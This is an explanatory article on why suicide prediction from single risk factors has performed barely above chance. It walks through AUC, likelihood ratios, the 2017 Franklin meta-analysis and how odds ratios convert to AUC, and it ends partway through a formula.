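# Suicide Prediction from Risk Factors: Why Fifty Years of Research Did Little Better than Chance

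## What suicide prediction studies measure and how to read an AUC

Suicide prediction is the effort to tell, from information available now, which people will later think about suicide, attempt it or die by it. Hospitals use risk scales to sort patients into high and low risk, and the label often determines their treatment, as Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*. The scales draw on about fifty years of research on risk factors, which are characteristics, such as depression or a past attempt, that researchers measure beforehand and that are associated with a higher chance of the outcome. The best-known summary of that research, *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017), is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of other studies. It covered 365 studies and found prediction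 only slightly better than chance. It measured accuracy by AUC, or "area under the curve", on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUCs it found were about 0.56 to 0.58, and these are mostly averages of tests of one factor at a time.

### Ideation, attempt and death

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of ending one's life, with or without a plan. A suicide attempt is a non-fatal act of self-injury with some intent to die, and suicide is a death from injuring oneself with that intent. *About Suicide Prevention*, from the CDC, the US public-health agency, requires only "any intent" to end one's life for an attempt, so self-injury by someone ambivalent about dying still counts.

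Intent is hard to determine from a hospital record, so many hospital studies count self-harm, which is self-injury or self-poisoning whatever the intent. Reviewers differ on whether to accept self-harm as an outcome. In *Self-injurious thoughts and behaviors as risk factors for future suicide ideation*, Ribeiro, Franklin and colleagues required an outcome with at least some intent to die, so they included self-harm only as a possible predictor. Spittal and colleagues accepted hospital-treated self-harm and suicide as outcomes but excluded self-reported attempts. Two reviews of "suicidal behaviour" can therefore cover rather different people.

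Some outcomes are also much more common than others. For its 2025 survey, the US federal agency for mental health and substance use questioned more than 60,000 people (SAMHSA, 2026). It estimates that in the past year 5.3% of adults (13.9 million) had serious thoughts of suicide, 1.8% made a plan, and 0.9% (2.3 million) made an attempt. Among 12- to 17-year-olds, the shares were about two to three times as high, at 10.3%, 5.1% and 2.9%. The survey relies on self-reports and excludes people living in institutions, so the true figures may be somewhat different.

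Counts of deaths come from death certificates. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives a provisional count of 48,789 suicides in 2025, compared with 48,824 in 2024. A later provisional count in KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) puts 2025 nearly 250 above the year before. Both counts for 2025 are about 49,000, or roughly one US resident in 7,000, and some 47 adults reported an attempt for each of those deaths. WHO's *Suicide data* gives a less precise worldwide figure of more than 20 people attempting suicide for each adult who dies by it. WHO estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide worldwide in 2021, the latest year available, accounting for 1.1% of all deaths. The International Association for Suicide Prevention's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025) gives the corresponding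 age-adjusted rate as 8.9 per 100,000 people.

These proportions limit which outcomes a study can measure. A team that recruits 1,000 American adults at random and follows them for a year should expect about 53 to have serious suicidal thoughts, nine to attempt suicide and, most likely, none to die by suicide. Researchers who want to predict death have to recruit patients at higher risk, wait for many years, or use the records of whole health systems. Even then, some deaths will be misclassified. WHO notes that officials often record suicides as accidents or deaths of undetermined intent, and that only 86 of 183 member states have death registration good enough to use directly. If a coroner records a suicide as an accident, the study counts a correct prediction of that suicide as a false positive.

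### Measure once, wait, count

In a standard study, researchers assess a group of people once, by questionnaire, interview or medical record, then wait months or years and count who has had the outcome. *Predictors of future suicide attempt among adolescents with suicidal thoughts* used data from a large British project of this kind, which enrolled 14,541 pregnant women in the former county of Avon with due dates in 1991 and 1992 and has followed their children with questionnaires ever since. The team could compare what the children and their families had reported years earlier with which children later made a first attempt. *Variations in Suicide Risk and Risk Factors After Hospitalization for Depression*, a Finnish study, attributes the reliance on a single assessment to the difficulty of measuring risk factors accurately and at the right time.

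To show that something is a risk factor, researchers must measure it first and then wait for the outcome. Suppose a team interviews people in hospital the week after a suicide attempt and finds them more hopeless than a comparison group. Hopelessness may have led to the attempt, but the attempt, the injury or the hospital stay may equally have produced the hopelessness. A person trying to explain a recent attempt may also remember the preceding months as darker than they were. Laboratory measures have the same problem of timing. *Biological risk factors for suicidal behaviors* notes that most studies in its area are cross-sectional, meaning that they take the measure and the outcome at the same time, so it is unclear which measures come before suicidal behaviour and which merely accompany it.

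*How Do Risk Factors Work Together?* (2001) defines terms that much of the field has adopted. A correlate is anything associated with the outcome. A risk factor is a correlate shown to precede the outcome, and it is causal if changing it has been shown to change the outcome. Researchers usually have to record a factor before the outcome to show that it came first, but traits fixed at birth, such as genotype or year of birth, precede any suicide attempt no matter when they are recorded. A risk factor can help predict the outcome without being causal, but a treatment aimed at it requires evidence that it is causal.

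Studies that get the time order right can still differ in whom they include. A cohort study follows a whole group, so it can measure the base rate, which is the share of people who have the outcome within a stated period. A case-control study picks some people with the outcome and some without it and compares their earlier records. The researchers choose the share of people with the outcome, commonly half, according to Spittal and colleagues. *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* left out case-control studies, partly because they don't allow a direct calculation of how often people in each risk category die by suicide.

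### The two-by-two table

In a hypothetical cohort of 1,000 patients, researchers record one yes/no risk factor at the start and flag everyone who has it. Within a year, 50 of the 1,000 patients attempt suicide.

| | Attempted | Did not attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 95 | 115 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 855 | 885 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

In the four inner cells, the 20 are called true positives, the 95 false positives, the 30 false negatives and the 855 true negatives. The usual measures of accuracy are all calculated from these cells.

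Sensitivity is the share of people with the outcome whom the test flagged, here 20 of 50, or 40%. Specificity is the share of people without the outcome whom the test did not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. The other 10% were wrongly flagged, and this share is the false-positive rate. Both measures are calculated down the table's columns, which group people by their eventual outcome, and nobody knows that outcome on the day of the assessment.

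A clinician with a flagged patient has to read across the flagged row. Of the 115 people flagged, 20 went on to attempt suicide, which gives a positive predictive value (PPV) of about 17%. The positive likelihood ratio is the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of an attempt. It equals sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 40% over 10%, or 4. The odds before the test were 50 to 950, about 0.053, and multiplying them by 4 gives the odds in the flagged row, 20 to 95, or about 0.21.

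The odds ratio compares the two rows. The odds of an attempt are 20/95 with the factor and 30/855 without it, so the odds ratio is 6. Older studies of risk factors tend to report this number, often without the cell counts used to calculate it.

### The AUC as a count of pairs

Many predictors are scores rather than yes/no facts, and each threshold on a score gives a different two-by-two table. The AUC summarizes all of those tables in one number. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explained to radiologists that the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. The idea comes from perception experiments in which an observer was presented with two stimuli, one of pure noise and one containing a signal, and had to say which was which.

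In a small example, three people who later attempt suicide score 2, 5 and 7 on some scale, and four who don't attempt it score 1, 2, 4 and 6. Pairing each person in the first group with each person in the second gives 3 × 4 = 12 pairs. A pair counts as 1 point if the person who attempts suicide has the higher score, half a point if the scores are tied, and 0 otherwise.

- The person with 7 outscores all four of the others: 4 points.
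- The person with 5 outscores 1, 2 and 4 but not 6: 3 points.
- The person with 2 outscores 1, ties with 2, and falls below 4 and 6: 1.5 points.

The scale orders 8 pairs correctly, ties on one and gets 3 wrong. Counting the tie as half, the AUC is 8.5/12, or about 0.71. A scale unrelated to the outcome would order about as many pairs correctly as incorrectly, so its AUC would be near 0.5. An AUC well below 0.5 would mean that people with the outcome tend to score lower than people without it. Hanley and McNeil counted pairs the same way for one reader's ratings of CT images from 109 neurological patients, 51 with disease and 58 without. That gives 2,958 pairs, and the AUC was 0.893.

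The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score in the example were ten times as large, the AUC would still be 0.71. A model that ranks people well can therefore have a high AUC even if its probabilities are quite wrong, such as 40% when the true risk is 4%.

### Moving the cut-off

The "curve" in the name is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a term from radar and signal detection. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve* (2004) defines it as a plot of sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis. Each cut-off gives one point on the curve. With the seven people above, a strict cut-off flags only the person who scored 7, and lowering it step by step flags the others.

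| Flag scores of at least | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 6 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 5 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |

Joining these points gives a curve from the bottom left corner, where the test flags nobody, to the top right, where it flags everybody. The curve of a useless test would follow the diagonal between those corners, because the test would flag attempters and non-attempters at the same rate.

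The area under this line equals the pair count because the square can be divided into 12 tiles, one for each pair, with a column for each person who did not attempt suicide and a row for each person who did. The line passes above the 8 tiles where the person who attempted has the higher score and cuts the tied tile in half, so the area below it is 8.5 of the 12 tiles.

A yes/no factor has just one useful cut-off, so its "curve" is two straight segments that meet at a single point. The area then comes down to a short formula:

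AUC = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

Comparing pairs gives the same answer. For the factor in the cohort of 1,000, the chance that it flags the attempter and not the other person is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The chance of a tie, with both flagged or neither, is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.58. A tie counts as half because the factor gives no basis for choosing between the two people, so ties add 0.29. The total is 0.65, which is also the average of 40% and 90%.

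### What the AUC leaves out

A clinic has to act at a particular cut-off, while the AUC summarizes performance across all of them. *Receiver-operating characteristic (ROC) plots* (1993) counts this as an advantage of the method, but also warns that accuracy is not the same as practical value. A second yes/no factor with the two percentages swapped, giving 90% sensitivity and 40% specificity, would have the same AUC of 0.65 and the same odds ratio of 6. In the same 1,000 patients, it would miss 5 of those who attempt suicide, compared with 30 for the original factor, but it would flag 570 people who make no attempt that year, compared with 95.

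Which of the two is better depends on what happens to the people flagged. Several hundred unnecessary friendly phone calls may be acceptable if they reach 25 more people who are going to attempt suicide, but hardly anyone would accept several hundred unnecessary compulsory hospital admissions for the same gain. The AUC doesn't reflect this difference because it weights every misordered pair equally.

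The AUC calculation does not use the base rate either, because each pair has one person with the outcome and one without, however rare the outcome is. According to the manual of the statistics program MedCalc, sensitivity, specificity, the ROC curve and likelihood ratios do not depend on how common the condition is, while predictive values depend on it heavily. If researchers took 50 attempters and 50 non-attempters from the invented cohort, they could expect the original factor to flag 20 of the first group and 5 of the second. The PPV would then be 80% instead of 17%, but the AUC would still be 0.65. This assumes that the people without the outcome are of the same kind each time. A team that compares attempters with healthy volunteers rather than with other psychiatric patients will usually get a higher AUC from the same test.

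## The 2017 meta-analysis and its AUCs of 0.56 to 0.58

These AUCs come from 365 studies dating from 1965 to 2014. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors*, by a group led by the psychologist Joseph Franklin, draws 3,428 effect sizes from them, each measuring how strongly one risk factor was associated with one later outcome. Each study contributed about nine on average, because researchers can test many factors, such as age, drinking and diagnosis, against the same follow-up. The group pooled odds ratios, AUCs and hazard ratios, the last of which compare how fast an outcome accumulates in two groups. Prediction was about equally weak on all three measures and for ideation, attempts and deaths.

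### Finding and pooling the studies

Members of the group also wrote narrower reviews, each on one family of risk factors, that describe the search in detail. *Demographics as predictors of suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) covered characteristics such as age, sex, income and marital status. Two of the reviewers searched PsycInfo, PubMed and Google Scholar for papers published before 1 January 2015, using variants of "longitudinal" and "suicide", then checked the reference lists of the papers they found. They included peer-reviewed papers in English that used a demographic factor to predict ideation, attempts or deaths over time. They excluded treatment studies and papers that combined several outcomes as "suicidality". Of 2,541 papers, 159 qualified, and these contained 752 statistical tests.

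When a study had followed people up several times, the reviewers kept only the last result, which lengthened the average follow-up (9.4 years in this review). When a factor such as education had several levels, they compared the extremes, for example an advanced degree with middle school. This tends to make a factor look stronger, but the results hardly changed when they included the less extreme comparisons.

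To pool odds ratios, a meta-analyst takes the logarithm of each one, calculates a weighted average and converts it back. A fixed-effect analysis assumes that all the studies are estimating one true effect. Each study's weight is then 1/v, where v is the variance of its estimate, so large studies dominate. Franklin's group used a random-effects analysis, which assumes that the true effect differs from study to study. The weight becomes

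w = 1 / (v + τ²)

where τ² is the variance of the true effects between studies. Suppose a large study (v = 0.01) finds an odds ratio of 1 and a small study (v = 0.09) finds an odds ratio of 4. The fixed-effect average is 1.15. If τ² is 0.2, the random-effects average is 1.79, because the small study now has 42% of the weight where before it had 10%.

A random-effects model is the sensible choice for a pool that mixes divorce, depression and past attempts. Its average estimates the middle of a range of true effects, and single factors can lie well above or below it. But the model also gives relatively heavy weight to small studies, whose weak results are the most likely to go unpublished.

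### Fifty years of similar tests

According to the summary of the meta-analysis in *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score*, the pooled odds ratio for attempts was 1.5, and no category of risk factor had an AUC above 0.61, not even questionnaires designed to screen for suicide risk. Given 100 pairs of people, each with one person who attempted suicide and one who did not, using the best category instead of an average one would therefore rank only a few more pairs correctly.

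Five categories of risk factor accounted for nearly 80% of the tests: internalizing problems (depression, anxiety and other distress turned inward), externalizing problems (such as aggression and substance misuse), demographic factors, earlier self-injurious thoughts and behaviours, and stressful life events. The average study lasted nearly ten years, and prediction was no better in longer studies than in shorter ones.

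The group found no improvement in prediction across the fifty years. Franklin and Ribeiro present this partly as a verdict on half a century of research, but they also attribute it to researchers repeating the same kind of study. Nearly all the studies tested factors in isolation, over long periods, from the same few categories. If depression is only weakly linked to suicide attempts ten years later, a study in 2010 should find about the same weak link as a study in 1975. The flat trend is therefore good evidence that the field stopped trying new designs, but much weaker evidence about what new designs could achieve.

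The narrower reviews agree with the large one. Huang and colleagues found that demographic risk factors had statistically significant but weak effects, and that supposedly protective demographic factors had no significant effect. They cite US figures showing that men's odds of dying by suicide are 3.5 times women's, but several of the studies they discuss detected no difference between the sexes. *Anxiety and its disorders as risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors*, by Bentley, Franklin and colleagues, found that anxiety, "as it has traditionally been studied", was a significant but weak predictor of suicidal ideation and attempts.

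### Past self-injury, supposedly the best predictor

If any single factor predicts suicide well, it should be a history of suicidal behaviour. WHO called a previous attempt "by far the strongest risk factor for suicide" in 2014, and individual studies have reported that past attempts multiply the risk of another attempt by more than 70. To test this, Ribeiro and colleagues selected 172 studies from 2,179 papers. These studies contained 494 tests of self-injurious thoughts or behaviours as predictors, and the researchers dropped 13 tests with extreme results.

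| Outcome | Tests pooled for the odds ratio | Odds ratio | Odds ratio corrected for publication bias | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 54 | 2.07 | 1.33 | no usable data |
| Attempt | 189 | 2.16 | 1.68 | 0.60 |
| Death | 144 | 1.54 | 1.51 | 0.62 |

These averages cover a very mixed set of predictors. The strongest was self-injury without intent to die, which had an odds ratio of 4.27 for a later attempt, though that figure comes from only eight tests. A past attempt had an odds ratio of 3.61 for another attempt (44 tests) and about 2 for death (21 tests). Past ideation had an odds ratio of 3.12 for later ideation. The averages also include suicidal behaviour in relatives or friends, and many tests on the details of past attempts, such as how strongly the person had intended to die. Such details make up 61 of the 144 tests for death, with a pooled odds ratio of only 1.30. The headline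 figure of 1.54 is therefore well below the odds ratio for having made an attempt.

The choice of sample also affected the results. About three-quarters of the tests for death came from samples in which everyone had a history of self-injurious thoughts or behaviours. The pooled odds ratio for death was 1.42 in those samples, compared with 2.10 among psychiatric patients and 2.82 in the general population. When every participant has such a history, researchers can't measure what the history itself adds to risk. They can only try to identify which participants are at greater risk than the others, which is harder. The review therefore underrates past self-injury as a marker in the general population, though even an odds ratio of 2.82 is far below what WHO's phrase would lead a reader to expect.

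To show what such ratios mean, Ribeiro and colleagues applied the largest, 4.27, to an estimated 0.31% yearly chance of an attempt in the United States. The result is about 1.3%, which they describe as still nearly zero. Their starting figure is low because they derived it from the death rate by assuming 25 attempts for each death. In the 2025 federal survey, 0.9% of American adults reported an attempt, and starting from that figure gives nearly 4%. Their conclusion still holds, since most people with the strongest single risk factor would make no attempt that year.

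Correcting for publication bias lowers the odds ratios further. Publication bias arises when striking results are more likely to be published than weak ones. To look for it, reviewers plot every estimate against its precision. Precise estimates should cluster near the average and imprecise ones should scatter evenly on either side, so a gap on the side of the weak results suggests missing studies. A method called trim and fill fills the gap with mirror images of studies on the opposite side, then recalculates the average. In the 2017 meta-analysis, it added 41 tests for attempts, 17 for ideation and 4 for deaths.

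The correction is largest for ideation, where the evidence of bias is weakest. Two statistical tests for a lopsided plot gave p-values of 0.09 and 0.10 for ideation, above the usual threshold of 0.05, while both were below 0.001 for attempts. A plot can also be lopsided because small studies recruit different people or ask different questions. The ideation studies did differ, since sampling error accounts for only about 6% of the variation in their results. The corrected figure of 1.33 for ideation is a plausible low estimate, and the true average may well be higher. The case for a correction is stronger for attempts, and 1.68 is probably nearer the truth than 2.16.

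The confidence intervals in these reviews are also probably too narrow. Ribeiro and colleagues removed duplicate analyses, but the 494 tests came from 172 studies, so many tests share participants. Counting each test as separate evidence makes the average look more certain than it is.

### A likelihood ratio that does not fit

The same review's pooled results for suicide deaths seem inconsistent at first. Ribeiro and colleagues report a sensitivity of 10% and a specificity of 86%, which means a false-positive rate of 14%. The positive likelihood ratio should then be 10/14, or 0.71, which would mean that people with the risk factor were less likely to die by suicide than people without it. But the review reports a ratio of 1.57, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.37 to 1.81.

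Both numbers can be arithmetically correct, because a reviewer can pool studies in more than one way. One way is to add up the people in all the studies and calculate a single sensitivity and specificity from the totals. Another is to calculate a likelihood ratio within each study and average the ratios. Two invented studies show how far apart the results can be.

| | Flagged among those who died | Flagged among survivors | Likelihood ratio |
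|---|---|---|---|
| Study A, rare factor | 24 of 400 (6%) | 160 of 4,000 (4%) | 1.5 |
| Study B, common factor | 30 of 100 (30%) | 1,200 of 6,000 (20%) | 1.5 |
| Counts added together | 54 of 500 (10.8%) | 1,360 of 10,000 (13.6%) | 0.79 |

In each study, the factor is 1.5 times as common among those who died as among survivors. Most of the deaths come from study A, and its factor is rare, so the combined sensitivity is low. Most of the survivors come from study B, and its factor is common, so the combined false-positive rate is higher. The last row therefore mostly compares people who died in study A with people who survived in study B. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

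Ribeiro and colleagues name the program they used for these calculations, Meta-DiSc, but don't give its pooling formulas, so we can only infer that the same thing happened in their data. The narrow confidence intervals support this inference. They run from 86% to 86% for specificity and from 10% to 11% for sensitivity, as one would expect from treating all participants as one very large sample. An average over 52 tests with differing results should have a much wider interval, as the likelihood ratio does. The number of participants with any self-injurious thoughts or behaviours also varied widely between studies, from 4 to 48,649, with a median of 79. For attempts the discrepancy is small, since the pooled sensitivity of 26% and specificity of 87% imply a likelihood ratio of 2.0 and the review reports 1.77.

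The 1.57 is more trustworthy than the 10% and 86% because it comes from comparing people whom the same researchers assessed in the same way. The "extremely poor sensitivity" that the review reports for deaths may partly reflect the mixture of studies.

The pooled AUC is harder to defend. Averaging sensitivity and specificity, as for a single yes/no factor, gives 0.48 for deaths, slightly worse than guessing, but the review's figure is 0.62. Reviewers who pool yes/no tests usually plot each one as a single point on the ROC plot, fit a smooth curve through the points and measure the area beneath it. If most of the points are in the bottom left corner, where sensitivity and the false-positive rate are both low, much of the curve is extrapolation and the area depends heavily on the formula chosen for the curve. The points also come from different factors in different populations, so the curve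 doesn't describe any test a clinician could use.

Another reason to doubt the ranking is that deaths have a lower odds ratio and likelihood ratio than attempts but a higher AUC. The pooled AUCs in the 2017 meta-analysis range only from 0.56 to 0.58, and a difference of 0.02 is evidently too small to interpret. The broad finding holds whichever curve the reviewers fitted, because odds ratios around 1.5 to 2 and likelihood ratios below 2 also indicate weak prediction.

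### One factor at a time

All these averages measure only how well one characteristic, usually recorded once, identifies the people who will have the outcome, often years later. Franklin's group wrote that studies rarely examined several risk factors together. Walsh, Ribeiro and Franklin (2017) name testing predictors in isolation as a major reason prediction has been close to chance. In the review of past self-injury, only 12.5% of the tests adjusted for other factors. Even an adjusted odds ratio estimates only what one factor adds when the others stay constant, rather than combining all the factors' contributions into one score.

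The average AUC of single risk factors doesn't limit how well the factors could predict together. Suppose ten factors each have an AUC of 0.58, and each is a score with a bell-shaped distribution, equally spread among people who attempt suicide and people who don't. The two groups' averages then differ by about 0.29 standard deviations on each score. If the scores are unrelated to one another within each group, adding them multiplies that difference by the square root of ten, to 0.90 standard deviations, and the sum has an AUC of 0.74.

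But real risk factors overlap. People who are depressed are more likely to feel hopeless, sleep badly and drink, so a second or third factor often adds little information to the first. If every pair of the ten scores has a correlation of 0.3, the AUC of the sum drops to 0.63. The 2017 average is compatible with either result.

The meta-analysis also does not measure the accuracy of clinicians' predictions. Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026), in *Suicide risk assessment*, object that it has limited significance for practice because no therapist would judge a patient's risk on one or two factors. Clinicians form an impression from many risk and protective factors. That impression may be no more accurate than a single factor, but finding out requires studies that record clinicians' predictions and then count outcomes.

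Franklin made a similar point about what researchers had tested. In Medical Xpress' *After decades of research, science is no better able to predict suicidal* (2016), a reprint of an American Psychological Association press release, he says few scientists believe that hopelessness, measured once, will predict suicide over the next ten years. Most would propose something more specific, such as that a rapid rise in hopelessness may raise risk for some hours, days or weeks in an elderly man who has just lost his wife, has a history of suicidal behaviour and is physically ill. The studies had not tested ideas of that kind.

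This makes one of Franklin and Ribeiro's conclusions difficult to accept. They argue that a causal link can never be stronger than the association over time between a factor and an outcome, so the factors in existing theories of suicide must be weak causes at best. But an association can understate a cause. If staff prevent attempts by watching their most hopeless patients closely, hopelessness will look less dangerous in the records than it is. The 2017 paper was also more careful, noting that past research was too narrow to test most theories closely. A study of one condition over ten years can't refute a theory about how several conditions combine over a few days.

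### "No better than chance"

The paper describes prediction from risk factors as "only slightly better than chance". The American Psychological Association's release, as carried by Medical Xpress, opens by saying that experts' ability to predict an attempt is "no better than chance". This omits "slightly" and turns a finding about risk factors into one about experts. In the same release, Franklin went further, saying that an expert who had assessed a patient's risk factors in depth would do no better than someone who had never met the patient and flipped a coin. His study had not tested any experts this way. Heller (2016), in *50 years of research fails to improve suicide prediction*, quotes him a few days later as saying, "Nothing was better than chance."

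The exaggeration appears in writing for professionals as well as in journalism. National Elf Service's *Predicting suicide attempts in adolescents*, a blog post about research, takes the meta-analysis to mean that one might as well flip a coin to predict an attempt. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, a paper in a psychiatric journal, describes "traditional clinical detection" as hardly better than chance. That may be true, but the meta-analysis could not establish it because it averaged tests of single risk factors.

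The difference between "slightly better" and "no better" than chance is small but real. In a group of patients of whom 5% will attempt suicide, the likelihood ratio of 1.77 from the review of past self-injury raises a flagged patient's chance of an attempt to about 8.5%, while flagging patients by coin toss would leave it at 5%. That increase is too small to justify keeping someone in hospital.

The word "accuracy" also causes confusion. Franklin and Ribeiro write that random guessing is right about 50% of the time and that no known risk factor does much better than 60%. If these figures are AUCs, they describe how well a risk factor ranks pairs of people, not the share of patients a clinician would classify correctly. In the group with a 5% attempt rate, predicting "no attempt" for every patient would be right 95% of the time but would identify nobody at risk.

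In the press release, Franklin recommends that clinicians keep using their guidelines, because expert consensus produced most of them and they may be effective, but he calls for urgent studies to find out. Franklin and Ribeiro are more critical of the lists of risk factors that government agencies and foundations publish, which they say rest on reasoning and lack an empirical basis. The two positions are compatible, because a checklist can prompt a useful conversation even if none of its items predicts much alone, though the meta-analysis provides no evidence that the guidelines work.

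### The call for machine learning and the replies

At the end of the 2017 paper's summary, the group calls for a move from risk factors to "machine learning-based risk algorithms", which are computer programs that use past cases to determine how to combine many pieces of information. Walsh and colleagues argue that accurately predicting suicide attempts may require complex combinations of hundreds of factors, which traditional statistics are poorly suited to handle.

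Franklin and Ribeiro support this with an idea from the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who in 1965 analysed causes as "INUS conditions". An INUS condition is an insufficient but necessary part of a set of conditions that is itself sufficient, though not necessary, for the effect. A short circuit can cause a house fire in this sense. It burns the house down only if something flammable is nearby and nobody puts the fire out, and a different set of conditions could have burned down the same house. If suicide has causes of this kind, a factor may be essential in one person's case, absent from another's and harmless in most people who have it. Each factor alone would then predict poorly, as the meta-analysis found, but a program that could detect the dangerous combinations might predict well.

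The weak results fit this view but don't confirm it, because they would look the same if suicide depended largely on events that nobody can record in advance. In that case, no combination of recorded factors would help much. Early results encouraged the group. In the press release, Franklin describes algorithms with more than 80% accuracy, and he and Ribeiro give a figure of about 90%, citing a model they had built with Colin Walsh, which was then in press. Neither percentage means much without knowing which measure of accuracy was used and whether the model stayed as accurate on new patients.

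*Known unknowns and unknown unknowns in suicide risk assessment* points out that researchers have no widely accepted way to combine the many risk factors they have identified, and questions whether any combination can be clinically useful. It cites Pokorny's landmark prospective study from more than thirty years earlier. Pokorny found that scores of items were significantly associated with suicide, but concluded that no item "or any combination of items" identified to a useful degree the particular people who would die by suicide.

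Teismann and colleagues extend the objection to artificial intelligence. They accept that the 2017 meta-analysis provides little evidence about combined assessments, but conclude from other reviews that composite scores, clinicians and algorithms are all not accurate enough for individual patients. They consider the limit structural, mainly because suicide is rare, and think better methods are unlikely to remove it. Rarity explains why few flagged patients die by suicide, but it can't explain an AUC of 0.58, because the AUC does not depend on the base rate. An AUC that low means the factors themselves are poor at distinguishing people who will have the outcome from people who won't.

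Combining factors does seem to improve prediction. A 2016 meta-analysis of models and scales that combined several factors found a pooled odds ratio of 4.8 for suicide. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* calls this figure modest, but it is about three times the odds ratio that Ribeiro and colleagues found for individual self-injurious thoughts and behaviours.

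## Why a real risk factor can barely tell people apart

An odds ratio of 4.8 would count as a strong association in most medical research, but it corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.73. The pooled odds ratio of 1.5 for single risk factors and later suicide attempts corresponds to an AUC of about 0.56. An odds ratio compares two groups, and it can be statistically significant even when most of their members look alike. The AUC depends on how much the individual members of the groups overlap, so it stays low in that case.

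### Two overlapping curves

Suppose that people who will not attempt suicide average 50 on some questionnaire, with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of them score between 40 and 60. People who will attempt suicide average 52.2, with the same spread. Each group's scores form a bell curve, and the two curves nearly coincide because their averages are only 0.22 standard deviations apart. Statisticians call this distance Cohen's *d*. Of the people who will attempt suicide, 59% score above 50, but so do half of those who will not.

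Two formulas lead from an odds ratio to *d* and from *d* to the AUC:

d = ln(OR) × √3/π

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

ln is the natural logarithm, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution (a bell curve) that lies below x. The second formula follows from the definition of the AUC as a count of pairs. If we draw one person from each group and subtract the non-attempter's score from the attempter's, the difference has an average of *d*. Its standard deviation is √2, because the scores are independent and their variances, 1 each, add up. Φ(d/√2) is the chance that this difference is above zero, meaning that the attempter has the higher score.

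The first formula treats the odds ratio as a comparison of people above and below some cut-off on a score. It assumes the scores follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal curve. The odds ratio is then the same at every cut-off, and its logarithm equals the distance between the two averages on a scale whose standard deviation is π/√3, or about 1.81, so dividing the logarithm by 1.81 gives *d*.

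An odds ratio of 1.5 has a natural logarithm of 0.405, which corresponds to a *d* of 0.22 and an AUC of 0.563. *Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen's d* (Salgado, 2018) lists the equivalent *d* for 500 values of the AUC. The last column of the table below shows the sensitivity at a cut-off that wrongly flags 5% of people without the outcome.

| Odds ratio | Distance between averages (*d*) | AUC | Sensitivity at 5% false positives |
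|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 8% |
| 2.1 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 11% |
| 8.7 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 32% |
| 93 | 2.5 | 0.96 | 80% |

The odds ratio of 1.5 and the AUCs of 0.56 to 0.58 in the 2017 meta-analysis are therefore nearly the same result expressed in two measures. The AUC of 0.62 for deaths in the review of past self-injury fits less well, because it corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.2, but the review found 1.54.

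*Assessment of the value of polygenic risk scores* (Hingorani, 2025) uses the demanding standard in the table's last row to define a good screening test. Polygenic risk scores add up the effects of many genetic variants on a person's risk of a disease. Across 28 common diseases, the typical score detected 11% of future patients at a 5% false-positive rate, about the same as in the table's row for an odds ratio of 2.1. Flagging 5% of people at random would detect 5% of future patients.

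The conversion requires scores that are roughly bell-shaped and equally spread in both groups, and it requires the right kind of odds ratio. Studies of a continuous score often report the odds ratio per point, which depends on the scale's units. An odds ratio of 1.05 per point looks negligible, but on a scale with a standard deviation of 10 it amounts to 1.63 per standard deviation. Neither odds ratio should be used in the first formula. With normal, equally spread scores, the logarithm of the odds ratio per standard deviation is already *d*, so the AUC here would be about 0.63.

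### Rare factors miss people and common ones flag too many

Many risk factors have only two values, such as whether a patient has a particular diagnosis. For these factors, the formulas can greatly overestimate the AUC. They convert an odds ratio of 10 into an AUC of about 0.82. But suppose a factor with this odds ratio is present in 5% of people without the outcome. Their odds of having it are 5 to 95, or 0.053. The odds for people with the outcome are ten times that, or 0.53, so about 34% of them have the factor. The AUC is the average of the sensitivity (34%) and the specificity (95%), which is only 0.65. The factor leaves 64% of pairs tied, mostly because neither person has it.

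The result depends on how common the factor is, even when the odds ratio stays at 10:

| People without the outcome who have the factor | People with the outcome who have it | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 0.54 |
| 5% | 34% | 0.65 |
| 24% | 76% | 0.76 |
| 50% | 91% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 98% | 0.59 |

The rarest factor in the table misses 91% of the people who will have the outcome. The most common one misses hardly any of them but flags four-fifths of the people who won't have it. A yes/no factor with an odds ratio of 10 can reach an AUC of at most 0.76, and even then it misses about a quarter of the people who will have the outcome and wrongly flags about a quarter of those who won't.

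Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2005), in *Limitations of the Odds Ratio*, the working-paper version of a 2004 journal article, made this argument to medical researchers who were reporting odds ratios as evidence that a marker could predict disease. Their starting point was a rearrangement of the two-by-two table:

OR = [sensitivity / (1 − sensitivity)] × [(1 − false-positive rate) / false-positive rate]

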